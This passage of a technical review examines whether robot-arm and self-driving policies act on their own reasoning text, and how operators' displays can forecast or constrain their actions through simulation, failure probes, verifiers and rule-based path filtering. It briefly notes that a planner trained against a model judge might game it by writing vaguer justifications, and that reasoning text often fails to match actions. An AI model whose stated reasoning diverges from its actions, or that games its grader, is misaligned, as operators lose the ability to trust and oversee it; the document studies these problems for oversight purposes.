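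In both studies, gibberish did this policy little harm, presumably because it could still rely on the instruction. The results differ for wrong object names. Karnik and colleagues altered the scenes with new textures and clutter, and changed the text only in chunks that mentioned an object. If their 100 runs also came from all four sets of tasks, as in their main evaluation, the scene would help reveal the goal in most of them. That would hide much of the effect, though perhaps not all of it, since they estimated a gain of one point from changing object names, with a margin of about six either way. A storeroom where the operator might ask for either the can or the carton is more like LIBERO-Goal, where the text seems to matter. All of this evidence comes from one robot-arm policy in simulation.

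### Correcting a driving model's text

TRUST helped Alpamayo-1.5 more, raising the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. On a sample of 100 scenes, a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also found an improvement, from 67.8% to 79.5%. In one scene the model wrote that the car should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, but the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow. Karnik and colleagues replaced the text with one that called for stopping at the line. The average distance between the recorded path and the best of six sampled paths then fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres.

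They also let the model drive 888 recorded clips in a simulator, with and without corrections. They classed 300 clips as hard because the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Among these, the number of clips with a collision fell from 46 (15.3%) without corrections to 32 (10.7%) with them. Across all 888 clips, the share with a collision fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. By subtraction, about 98 of the other 588 clips had a collision without corrections and about 104 with them.

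A model with some randomness will usually do better on a second attempt at clips chosen because it did badly on them. This may explain part of the improvement in the car's distance from the recorded path. At its worst point in each hard clip, the uncorrected car was 67.3 metres from the path on average. TRUST reduced this to 59.6 metres, but picking the best of four texts that the model generated by itself already reduced it to 61.7. The fall in collisions is harder to explain this way, because the best-of-four method left them at 15.3% and the hard clips were not chosen for their collisions.

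Karnik and colleagues cite the car's braking as evidence that it acts on its reasoning text. On the hard clips, TRUST raised the number of sentences that mentioned slowing, stopping or yielding from 2,701 to 6,066, and the "total speed change" after these sentences went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. The paper does not state what the total is summed over. It is more likely an average per clip than a sum over all the sentences, which would mean that each of the 2,701 slowed the car by only three millimetres per second. Without TRUST there were nine such sentences per clip, so each would have slowed the car by 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.2 with TRUST.

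Either way, most of the increase comes from the larger number of sentences, which is weak evidence. If the car was going to slow down for a junction anyway and TRUST changes "keep speed" to "slow down", the slowing now counts towards the total, although the car drives exactly as before. The team's speed measurement also favours finding a decrease, because it compares the speed at the time of the sentence with the lowest of three readings over the next second. The drop in the car's average excess over the recorded driver's speed from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second is better evidence. TRUST changed only the text, so this difference and the one in collisions must have come through the text.

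### Two accounts of Alpamayo-1.5

Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and driving as weak, while Karnik and colleagues call the text of the same model an actionable interface for safety. Their measurements differ less than these summaries. Both teams found that changing the meaning of the text changes the path, and in Manalu and colleagues' table, Alpamayo-1.5 is the model that responds most consistently to meaning. Even if the text has only a partial effect on each path, it can still prevent collisions. The editing tests looked at one 6.4-second path per scene, but in the simulator the car repeatedly computes a new path, with about 20 braking sentences per hard clip, so small reductions in speed can add up.

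The two teams' changes to the text also differ in whether they agree with the camera images. An edit that turns "stop for the pedestrian" into "proceed" contradicts the images. A correction from TRUST usually brings the text into line with them, and TRUST intervenes only where the text is already going wrong, which may often be where the model is undecided. Text might well change the action of an undecided model but not that of a confident one. Language-model agents, which choose actions in software, show a similar pattern. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 396 transplants of reasoning from one decision into another. The action that belonged to the transplanted reasoning got a probability of 60–67%, and the agent's original action 13–17%. The text had less influence when the agent had a stronger preference for an action. Nobody has shown the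 same for a car, but a simple test would be to sample several paths per scene without text and check whether edits change the car's path more in scenes where the samples disagree.

The accounts still differ on steering. The simulator evidence concerns braking, while the left-or-right check concerns the side on which the path ends. Alpamayo-1.5's text may control speed better than direction, or bends in the road may have hidden a real effect on direction. To find out, researchers would have to report the edits to speed and steering separately, and measure steering from the centre of the lane. Until then, a passenger has some reason to expect the car to slow when the screen reads "slow down", but little reason to rely on "nudge left".

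## Predicting the policy from outside

Reasoning text is an unreliable guide to what a policy will do, and some policies generate none. Engineers can instead forecast the policy's behaviour. They can run a copy of it many times in a simulated storeroom, so that the display shows how often the arm ends up holding the can and how often the carton. They can read the numbers inside the network while the real arm works, and turn them into a warning light or the name of a likely target. Or they can look up what the policy did in response to similar requests in the past, and show that behaviour next to the instruction.

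### Running a copy of the policy in simulation

A simulation can use the unmodified policy, so the forecast includes the policy's own mistakes, but it has to supply the rest of the world. A conventional physics simulator needs a 3D model of every object, and matching its images to those from the real cameras can take months. A separate world model needs only a camera image. It is a video generator that predicts the next images from the current one and the robot's commands.

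*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes how the two networks take turns. If *ô* is the current image, *l* the instruction and *A* an action chunk, then

*A*ₜ = policy(*ô*ₜ, *l*), next images = world model(*ô*ₜ, *A*ₜ).

The loop starts from a real image. If the display gives the copy the same starting noise as the robot's policy, both will produce the same first chunk. After that, an error in a generated image can change the copy's next action, which leads to more wrong images.

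Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team compared such forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the views of four cameras around a two-armed robot. They then ran eight versions of a VLA in the simulator on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with each run lasting eight seconds, and people judged the videos. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

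The team also tested unfamiliar scenes by using an image-editing program to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or a new object to the picture, then rebuilding the scenes on a real table. When they added a new object, they instructed the robot to move it instead of the original one. For the best version of the policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across the changes was 0.86, but with so few kinds of change, a correlation that high could still be due to chance. The videos also showed a mistake that would matter in the storeroom. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for a banana, an object it had been trained on. Such mistakes made up a significant portion of the best version's failures with new objects. In another video, the gripper touched a person's hand after the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", and the real robot made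 the same mistake when the team staged the scene with props.

Other teams report even closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in a world model and found a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. *PiL-World* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 across several tasks and training stages. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, and its policies also failed in roughly the same mix of ways in simulation as in reality, which is closer to what an operator needs.

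These correlations describe average success over many runs, but the storeroom operator is watching a single reach. An average can be right when the individual forecasts are wrong, because false successes cancel false failures. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed 105 real episodes from seven policies in a world model, and people judged whether the generated videos showed success. The predicted success rate for each policy was off by only 4.8 percentage points on average. However, the published percentages imply that the model reproduced three of the nine real successes and turned seven of the 96 real failures into successes, so only three of its ten predicted successes were real. A fixed label reading "this will fail" would have been right 96 times, compared with 92 for the model.

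The model also received the actions that the real robots had carried out, an advantage that a live forecast lacks. The same is true of *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies. A replay tests the world model but doesn't forecast what the policy will choose.

### Where the simulated scene goes wrong

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, replayed recorded actions in seven world models and compared the resulting videos with what had happened. About 40% of the attempts that people had recorded were failures, such as an empty grasp. The models reproduced the arm much better than the objects. On one robot, over the first 30 seconds, the model Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's. In one example the arm moved correctly, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open in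 the video.

The team also replayed 60 episodes in which π0.5 had controlled the robot. A vision-language model checked the end of each attempt against conditions such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". The best world model met 62% of these conditions on average, and the worst 27%. Scores also fell over time, with the strongest model overall dropping from 86 after ten seconds to 63 after two minutes.

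For the storeroom, this suggests that a simulation should predict the target better than the outcome. The can and the carton stay still until the gripper touches something, so up to that point the world model only has to generate images of the arm moving. A designer could end the simulation at first contact and show which object the gripper reached. The remaining risk is that the generated images blur the two labels and the simulated copy of the policy chooses a different object from the real one.

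A simulated success rate is harder to use, because it can be too high or too low. The DeepMind simulator's rates were too low, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that ordinary world models showed failed grasps succeeding, most visibly for policies that seldom succeeded, though it compared them with a physics simulator, not real robots. A display should correct the rate against earlier real runs before showing it, or leave it out.

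Compute time limits how soon the forecast can appear. *Back on Track* (2026) reports that two methods that query a video model before each intervention take 2 seconds and 20 seconds, while its own compact model, which doesn't produce video, takes 108 milliseconds. In two seconds, the storeroom gripper moves 40 centimetres, most of the way to the shelf. Using fewer denoising steps saves time, but *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that with only two steps, some world models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order.

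The display also needs many runs. If the policy goes for the carton one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that none of ten simulated runs will show it, and about a 12% chance with 20 runs. Simulation would therefore be more practical before the arm starts, while the operator is still deciding whether to send the command. A result such as "17 of 20 runs reached the can" would be useful then, but it would go out of date as soon as someone moved the can.

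### Warnings from inside the network

Reading the policy's internal state is much faster, because the policy computes it anyway. A probe is a small network trained to predict something from this state, usually whether the run will fail. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to the backbones of π0.5 and of GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. The probe takes 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics card and outputs a failure score and a guess at the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp.

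The team labelled when each failed run went wrong and trained the probe only on the steps before that, since later steps would teach it to recognise failures that had already happened. They scored it by the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20 out of 100. With π0.5 in simulation, the probe scored 75 on tasks from its training and 48 on new ones. On a real robot, it scored 48 on tasks from its training and 26 on new ones, which is barely better than chance.

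Whether an operator should act on an alarm also depends on how common failures are. If a fraction *f* of runs fail, the probe catches a fraction *c* of failures in time, and it raises a false alarm in a fraction *a* of successful runs, then the chance that an alarm is real is at least

*f c* ÷ (*f c* + (1 − *f*) *a*).

Suppose the storeroom arm fails in 5% of reaches, and the probe catches 70% of failures but also raises false alarms in 15% of successes. In 1,000 reaches, the probe would raise 35 correct alarms and about 143 false ones, so about one alarm in five would be real. Podolinsky and colleagues guarantee that at least 58–71% of alarms are real on the tasks they calibrated for, presumably because failures were much more common there.

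A warning can also come before the end of a run but too late to help. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, therefore compared the timing of warnings with a point of no return, the moment after which the policy never again had more than about a 10% chance of success. They estimated this chance by restoring saved states of simulated runs and letting the policy continue from each one several times. Their policy was OpenVLA, which succeeded in 52% of 500 runs on ten long household tasks.

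| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

Rogers and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder instead of reading the raw numbers directly. This network rewrites each internal state as a list of 2,048 features, at most 64 of which can be active at once. Because so few are active, a person may be able to work out what each one responds to. Before the point of no return, the features separated upcoming failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5.

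### Signs of failure and signs of a goal

One of these features, number 480, was strongly active when the gripper hovered almost motionless near a coffee pot without lifting it. The robot failed in 29 of the 30 runs where this feature was most active. A display could use it to warn that the arm is stuck, but not to show which object the arm will reach for next.

A feature can also correlate with failure for reasons unrelated to the robot's choices. OpenVLA put both coffee pots on the stove in only 12% of its runs, so a feature that detected coffee pots in that scene would predict failure well even if it had no effect on the motion. Feature 480's strongest runs came from four different tasks, so detecting a single scene can't fully explain its record. Rogers and colleagues still offer their features only as candidate explanations. They had a vision-language model describe what each feature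 responds to and tested the descriptions on new clips. One description did worse than guessing, so an engineer should check each one before putting it on a screen.

To count as a sign of the arm's goal, a feature has to differ between reaches for the can and reaches for the carton in the same scene, and changing it should send the arm to the other object. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on π0.5 in simulation. They took 45 runs in which an altered instruction had led the policy to carry out another of its training tasks. For the same camera image, they computed the internal state that each of ten training instructions would produce, and ranked the ten by how close each state was to the one the altered instruction had produced. The task the robot carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 runs. Comparing only the wording of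 the instructions put it first in 22, and chance would put it first in four or five.

They then replaced the internal state during new runs with one from a different task. The arm ended nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 unaltered runs. It never completed the other task. The inserted state also contained that task's camera image, so the experiment doesn't show whether the arm was responding to the other task's goal or to a picture of where the object used to be. Even so, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. The ranking needs only one image, so a display could show the closest training task before the arm moves.

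Image attribution asks instead which parts of the picture influence the motion. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random regions of the camera image, run π0.5 again, and measure the squared change δ in its action. After *N* random blurrings, the influence of a region is

Σ δ (1 − *m*) ÷ (*N*(1 − *p*)),

where *m* is 1 if the region stayed sharp and 0 if it was blurred, and *p* is the chance of staying sharp. The result is a heat map that a screen could lay over the camera view. Across 41 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded less often when more of the influential regions lay on irrelevant things such as shadows and background texture. The correlation was −0.77, the strongest of five versions of the measure that they tried. This helps an engineer judge how a policy will cope with a type of task, but a bright patch on the carton would not tell the operator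 whether the arm was about to grasp the carton or avoid it.

The heat map also shows little about whether the instruction mattered. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cut the connections that let π0.5's instruction reach the images or the action. The policy still succeeded in 70.5% of runs on LIBERO-Spatial, down from 98.5%, because the task there can usually be inferred from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, success fell from 96% to 10.5%, about the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random.

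### What the policy has done before

If a scene or phrase can trigger a practised movement, a policy's past behaviour can help predict what it will do. Chen, Hou and colleagues tested π0.5 in situations where the practised movement might no longer be right. They changed the object or goal in the instruction, swapped the positions of objects, or moved the target by ten centimetres, then compared each run with the training tasks.

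The policy followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of 381 simulated runs. It repeated the task it had learned for that scene in 52% of all runs and did another practised task in 15%, and the few remaining familiar runs were mixtures. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27% and moved without a coherent aim in 4%. Excluding two changes for which the familiar movement could still be correct raised the familiar share to 87% of 291 runs. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and mostly agreed with the original labels. In the same tests, GR00T-N1.7 followed familiar behaviour in 73% of runs and the changed requirement in 14%.

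These failures could look competent to an operator. Asked to put a plate on the cabinet, the policy could cleanly grasp the usual bowl and put that there instead. It followed a target that the researchers had shifted by ten centimetres, so it was not replaying fixed coordinates. In all nine runs where they both swapped and shifted two objects, the arm tracked the object that now stood in the usual place, not the one named in the instruction. In the storeroom, swapping the can and the carton might similarly lead to a well-aimed grasp of the carton.

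A display could warn of this by showing the most likely familiar behaviour. It would store every training task with its instruction, a picture of the scene and a typical path. When the operator types a request, it would find the closest stored task, using both the scene and the internal-state ranking. If the practised movement would not satisfy the request, the screen could read "Requested: soup carton. Closest practised task: soup can. The arm may take the can." An operator who saw only the instruction would expect the carton. The display could also draw the practised path in a different colour from any path the policy predicts.

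A label that repeated the new request would have been right in about 27% of the 381 runs, and one that named the scene's original task in 52%. The researchers chose the changes to expose the problem, so these figures don't show how often it would arise in ordinary work. People also labelled the runs after watching them, and no one has yet scored such a display as a forecast. The ranking that found the right task in 34 of 45 cases covered only runs already known to have switched to another practised task. A working program would first have to predict whether the policy was about to follow the request, repeat the original task or switch to a third.

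The program would also have to show no warning when the change doesn't matter. Both policies handled reworded instructions and objects of a new colour far better than changes that called for a different movement. If the warning appeared at every new phrase, operators would soon ignore it. The program therefore needs a separate check on whether the practised movement would still work, perhaps by a vision-language model that compares the request with the stored task.

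### Unfamiliar scenes

Policies fail more often in unfamiliar scenes, where the forecaster may be just as unreliable. A probe learns from the same kinds of run it will later monitor, and its scores fell sharply on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues' method for setting the alarm threshold gives no threshold when the data don't support the requested error rates, which happened in four to seven of 14 tests. Where it did give one, false alarms stayed within the limit in every test on familiar tasks but in only 40–86% of tests on new ones. An operator could not tell from the warning light that the limit no longer held.

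A world model has a better chance than a probe of predicting what the policy will do, because its video generator has learned from web footage of far more objects than the policy has handled. The DeepMind team's edited scenes support this for new backgrounds and extra toys. The evidence is weaker for new objects to grasp, because all the policies did badly there and the simulator had little difference between them to detect.

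The record of past behaviour is likely to work best when a request is slightly unfamiliar, as when the operator asks for the carton in a scene where the arm has always fetched the can. When no stored task is close to the request, the record cannot support a forecast, and the screen should read "no forecast" instead of naming the nearest task. The record also applies to only one version of the policy. Chen, Hou and colleagues retrained π0.5 on scenes where the same instruction called for different movements, and its success with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. Warnings based on the old record would then be wrong more often, so engineers would have to rebuild the record after each update, and the screen should read "no forecast" until they have.

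## Making the policy follow what the display shows

An outside forecast is an attempt to describe the policy without changing it. Engineers can also change the robot's behaviour to fit the display. A modular robot already works this way, since its controller receives the line on the screen and tracks it. For learned policies, researchers have tried training the policy so that its actions match its own text, running only the proposed motions that fit the text, deleting proposed paths that contradict a stated fact, and interrupting the robot when the scene departs from the predicted video.

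These methods can make a display right more often, but they also make agreement between the displayed text and the robot's motion weaker evidence that the policy used the text. If a program discards every motion that contradicts the text, the remaining motions will match the text whether or not the policy used it.

### Rewarding agreement during training

Foutter and colleagues first checked whether a driving model's text improves automatically when its driving improves. On 200 road scenes, they compared checkpoints (saved versions) of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model from before and after its final reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The later checkpoint improved the car's sideways position most reliably where its text had also improved. But it often planned a better path where the text had stayed the same, or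 where the annotator preferred the earlier text. The team calls the connection inconclusive, so a designer who wants better text probably has to train for it.

They therefore trained their own planner on both the path and the text. It writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, then outputs a six-second path. The training rewards agreement along the five links of their consistency check. For each link, the table gives an invented failure in a scene where a tree has fallen across the car's lane and the lane to the left is clear. It also gives how often the link held in about 20,000 German test scenes after two kinds of training.

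| Link | Example of a failure | Trained on path error only | Trained on path error and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | The text describes a parked van, not a tree | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | The reason given is a red light that the description leaves out | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Justification and decision | The reason supports moving left, but the decision is "lane keeping" | 95.5% | 97.3% |
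| Decision and path | The decision is "lane change left", but the path goes straight on | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | The reason mentions slowing down, but the path speeds up | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | | 43.4% | 61.4% |

Without the last link, a path could fit the decision and still leave out something in the justification, because the decision is only a pair of labels, one for speed and one for steering.

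During training, a critic called Pinocchio scores the links. It is a small vision-language model that outputs the probability *c* that a link holds. To train it, the team collected 40,000 examples, some with natural errors and some that they had spoiled on purpose, for instance by swapping in the justification from another scene. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link. On a sample of 100 texts, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the link. The planner then received the reward

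−(average displacement error) + Σ log *c*, summed over the five links,

plus a smaller matter of formatting. If the terms enter the sum unscaled, a link to which the critic gives a 10% chance costs 2.3 points, as much as 2.3 metres of extra path error.

Agreement on all five links rose by 18 points, while the path error rose from 4.169 to 4.324 metres, or about 4%. A planner whose reward compared its text with the reference reasoning reached 57.5% agreement with a path error of 4.282 metres, so the critic's advantage in agreement over that simpler method is about four points. The critic runs only during training, so it adds no delay on the road, but nothing checks the text there either. After training with the critic, nearly four texts in ten still had at least one broken link.

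The measured improvement may also overstate what a passenger would notice. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also judged the final results, so the planner may have learned some patterns specific to Gemini's judgments. Gemini's instructions count a vague justification as consistent with any path, so a planner could score higher by writing less specific reasons. The formal definition compares the justification with the planner's own description, but the instructions have Gemini ignore that description and compare the justification with the camera image, so a justification that contradicts the description could pass.

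The reward also doesn't determine whether the text or the path has to change to match the other. A planner can compute its path from the images and learn to write text that fits it. A passenger who only reads the screen would benefit either way, but editing the text to redirect the car might not change the path.

They expected the benefits to appear mainly in rare situations, so they used Gemini to add hazards to 66 test images, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. The planner's text was appropriate in 18.2% of scenes and its path in 31.8%. Both were appropriate, and the text gave the right reason for the motion, in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The planner did better in one scene where a cyclist appeared. It wrote that it would slow down and did so, while Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would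 yield but steered without braking. However, the planner's path matched its text in only five of the 12 scenes where the text identified the hazard, so a passenger who read a correct warning on the screen could not have counted on the car to act on it.

### Running only the motion that matches the text

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, test a policy's motions against its text before the robot arm moves, without changing the policy's training. The policy writes out the steps of the task, the steps it has completed and the next step. It then generates movements until it outputs a marker signalling that it needs to write again.

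On ten long household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark that the policy was trained on, its text was always right, but the arm succeeded in only 92% of runs. When told to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket, the policy correctly wrote that it should now pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness. In this report's terms, it is a lack of consistency, because they compare only the text and the outcome.

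Their program, SEAL, goes through three stages each time the policy has written its next step.

1. It keeps the text fixed and samples ten candidate motions from the policy.
2. It runs each candidate in its own copy of a simulator, which supplies the policy's next images until the step is finished.
3. It gives GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, the first image of the task, the simulated final images and the text of the step, and asks whether the step has succeeded. The arm carries out the first candidate that passes.

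With SEAL, the storeroom operator's screen could show "pick up the soup can" next to the simulated image of the gripper holding the can, and the arm would not start until the two matched. GPT-4o's prompt includes a check that the gripper holds an object of the right shape, a can or a box. If the policy wrote "pick up the soup carton" by mistake, SEAL would steer the arm toward the carton, but the operator could see the error before the arm moved.

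| Tasks (simulated) | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Same objects, described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of practised steps | 38% | 53% |

These figures are for a policy trained on the largest of three datasets. With the smallest, the check did not help on new combinations, where success was 18% without it and 16% with it. SEAL can only choose among the motions the policy proposes, and a policy trained on little data may not propose a good one.

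The verifier's errors also matter more when the policy is poor. Suppose GPT-4o accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and the program keeps sampling until one passes. If the policy goes for the can nine times in ten, about 1% of accepted motions will be wrong. If it goes for the can one time in ten, half will be wrong, and in those the arm will take the carton while the display shows a tick beside the word "can". Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is touching an object, and does worse when something hides the object. The final images also don't show whether the arm knocked anything over on the way.

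In their experiments, the predicted outcome always matched the real one because the robot was itself simulated, and after a candidate passed, the program copied that candidate's final state into all the simulators. A physical arm would need a digital copy of the storeroom or a learned world model to predict outcomes. The world models that Duan and colleagues tested often got the outcome of a motion wrong. With such a model, the check would guarantee only that the text matches the simulated outcome, which may differ from what happens on the shelf.

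Sampling and checking ten candidates raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds, but each query to GPT-4o takes 7–10 seconds, and a physical arm could not begin a step until a query returned approval. Fetching the can involves at least two steps, grasping and placing, so the arm would stand still for 14–20 seconds unless the program checked the second step while the arm carried out the first. An operator might welcome the extra time to read the screen.

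SEAL makes the motion depend on the text through a verifier. If someone edits "can" to "carton", the verifier rejects motions that end with the can, and the arm takes the carton provided that the policy sometimes proposes it. An intervention test on the whole system would therefore find that the motion follows the text. But the policy may have computed all ten candidate motions from the images and the instruction, as it did when it wrote "soup" and reached for the cream cheese. An engineer who removed the verifier to save time would also remove much of the agreement between text and motion.

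### Deleting paths that contradict a stated fact

Simulating every motion is hard on a road. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) instead apply simple geometric rules to a driving planner's proposals. Their planner, Drive-JEPA, proposes 32 four-second paths, scores them and drives the best one. They froze the planner so that any change in the driving had to come from what they added. A separate vision-language model uses the camera images to fill in a fact sheet that includes the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the positions and speeds of other road users.

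A program then works out how the car would track each path and deletes the path if it breaks any of five rules:

- the car's corners may go no more than half a metre outside the stated free width of the road
- it must stay at least half a metre from every listed road user, assuming that each keeps its stated speed and direction
- it may not drive in an oncoming lane
- it may not cross the stop line at a red light
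- it may go no more than three metres beyond the stated free distance, which ends at the first point where the car must stop.

The planner picks the highest-scoring path among those that remain. If the fact sheet lists a red light and the planner's highest-scoring path crosses the line, the screen can show "path rejected: red light". This reason is correct in a way that reasoning text usually isn't, because the program would not have deleted the path for that reason without the entry on the sheet. The guarantee covers only the deletion, since the planner chose the replacement by its own scores, for reasons that nobody can read.

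Making the policy follow a displayed fact also doesn't make the fact true. On recorded road scenes, the model missed about a third of red lights. On navhard, a benchmark of difficult scenes, the rules changed the path in 1,221 of about 5,900 frames. The simulator confirmed in only 40% of those frames that the rejected path would have failed the corresponding test. So a passenger who reads "path rejected: red light" learns why the car changed its path, but can't be sure there is a red light.

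In the other four-fifths of frames, the rules changed nothing. The path usually agrees with the fact sheet, but the planner would have chosen it without the rules. If the screen shows "red light ahead" while the car brakes, the passenger will take the light as the reason, although the planner never received the fact sheet. A careful display would list facts separately and present one as a reason only when it led the rules to delete a path.

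Jain and colleagues also tested whether the content of the facts improves the driving, using a simulator score out of 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort. The rules raised the score on navhard from 41.2 to 43.6. But the planner's first choice is often bad in difficult scenes, so any change of path might help. As a control, they switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without consulting any fact. The rules beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the advantage might be zero. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the rules beat the corresponding control by 3.6 points, with an interval clearly above zero. Correct facts probably help, but the model's facts may not be accurate enough yet.

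Two learned components that received the same facts as inputs did not benefit. One of them re-ranks the 32 paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of frames, so they clearly influenced it. Yet its chosen path followed the fact sheet in only about half of the frames, and it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them. An intervention test that recorded only whether the motion changed would have passed this component, but a display needs the motion to change in the direction that the facts call for.

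The rules can also make a good planner worse. A new path scorer and a memory of the previous plan, neither of which reads the facts, raised the planner's score on navhard to 51.8. Adding only the rule about free distance brought it to 52.2, a difference within noise. On the ordinary scenes of a second benchmark, navtest, the same rule lowered the score from 90.2 to 88.2, mainly because it shortened paths that the car could have driven safely. Where the rule did help, it seems to have done so by making the car stop earlier, since it prevented failures even when the stated distance was wrong. The fact-writing model also ran offline, so a car would need enough computing power to run it live. If the sheet has no entry for a hazard, such as a fallen tree, no rule deletes the paths that hit it.

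### Comparing the predicted scene with the camera

A check made before the arm moves cannot detect a can slipping out of the gripper later. A world action model generates images of what should happen, and a program can compare them with the camera images while the arm works. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (FAVOR), by Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), does this with the version of Fast-WAM that generates its video before its actions. The model predicts 16 actions and four future images, one for every fourth action. After every four actions, a small network receives the predicted image, the camera image and the executed actions, and outputs a score for how badly the run has gone off course.

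Qin and colleagues trained this network because a direct comparison of images can flag small, harmless errors in the generated images and miss an empty gripper, which may change only a few pixels. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of successful runs in a calibration set. The trained network then caught 97.1% of failed runs, while a plain pixel comparison caught 67.6%. The network's AUC was 0.992.

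Even so, most alarms could be false, because this policy fails in only about 2% of its runs on LIBERO. The results also come from ranking whole runs by their highest score, and Qin and colleagues note that the score may rise only after the error has become irreversible.

After an alarm, the program discards the remaining actions. Replanning from the current camera image hardly helped, as success went from 97.85% to 97.92% on LIBERO and stayed at 72.60% on LIBERO-Plus, the version with altered scenes. The model learned from successful demonstrations, so it has little experience of situations such as a can lying on its side, and its new video may be as wrong as its new actions. FAVOR therefore keeps the old prediction as the goal. A vision-language model compares the predicted image with the current one and writes a short command, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". The robot follows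 that command for up to 64 actions at a time until the predicted condition returns, and then resumes the task.

For an operator, FAVOR comes closer to commitment in Bratman's sense than replanning does. If the display shows the can in the gripper and the can then slips, replanning replaces the picture with a new one, and the operator has to start again with that. FAVOR keeps the original picture as the goal and tries to achieve it.

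The command by itself had almost no effect, because this model largely ignores its instruction. With the same camera image, the original instruction and an empty one gave nearly identical patterns of attention inside the network. The program therefore exaggerates the influence of the command while the model generates its video:

*v* = *v*(no instruction) + γ [*v*(command) − *v*(no instruction)],

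where *v* is the network's estimate of how to turn noise into video. With γ = 1 this is ordinary generation, and in the team's example the predicted video ignored the command "pick up the cup". With γ = 3 the arm in the video left its old course but did not reach the cup, and with γ = 5 it grasped it. A display that simply printed the command would have been misleading at the first two settings. Here the predicted video is the better guide, since the actions come from it.

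FAVOR raised success only slightly, to 98.10% on LIBERO (ten more successes in 4,000 runs) and 72.98% on LIBERO-Plus (about six more in 1,698). Either gain could be due to chance. The method also needs a policy that generates video while it runs, which makes each chunk much slower to compute.

An earlier system, described in *When to Trust Imagination* (2026), uses the comparison to save some of that time. Its verifier decides whether the robot can continue with the rest of its predicted actions or must replan, so the robot executes long stretches when events are predictable and short ones when they are not. This would also help a display that draws the action chunk, because the robot would discard less of the line in predictable phases. But the display could not show in advance how much of the line the robot will execute, because the verifier decides that as the images arrive.

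A match between the predicted and the real images shows that the forecast was right up to that moment. It does not guarantee that the forecast will be right in the next second, and it is little evidence that the policy chose the right target. If the video shows the gripper taking the carton and the arm then takes the carton, every comparison passes even if the carton is the wrong target, so the operator has to notice the mistake in the video. A long series of matches also does not show that the video produced the actions, since the action network in this version of Fast-WAM also receives the current image and the instruction.

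### When no motion passes the check

A display meant to agree with the robot's actions needs a rule for cases where the program cannot make them agree. In Jain and colleagues' system, if all 32 paths break a rule, the car drives the planner's original choice, so the fact sheet could list a red light while the car crosses the line. FAVOR's controller intervenes at most once in a run and then stops making comparisons, so it raises no alarm if the can slips a second time. SEAL has nothing to select when none of its ten candidates achieves the written step.

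These fallbacks suit a benchmark, where a robot that stops has failed the task. A supervised robot can instead stop and alert its operator. The storeroom arm could show "no motion found that picks up the can", and the operator would learn more from that message than from any of the accepted motions. Stopping can be dangerous for a car in traffic, so the screen would at least have to show that the check has failed and that the stated facts no longer limit the path. Otherwise the passenger would keep relying on them.
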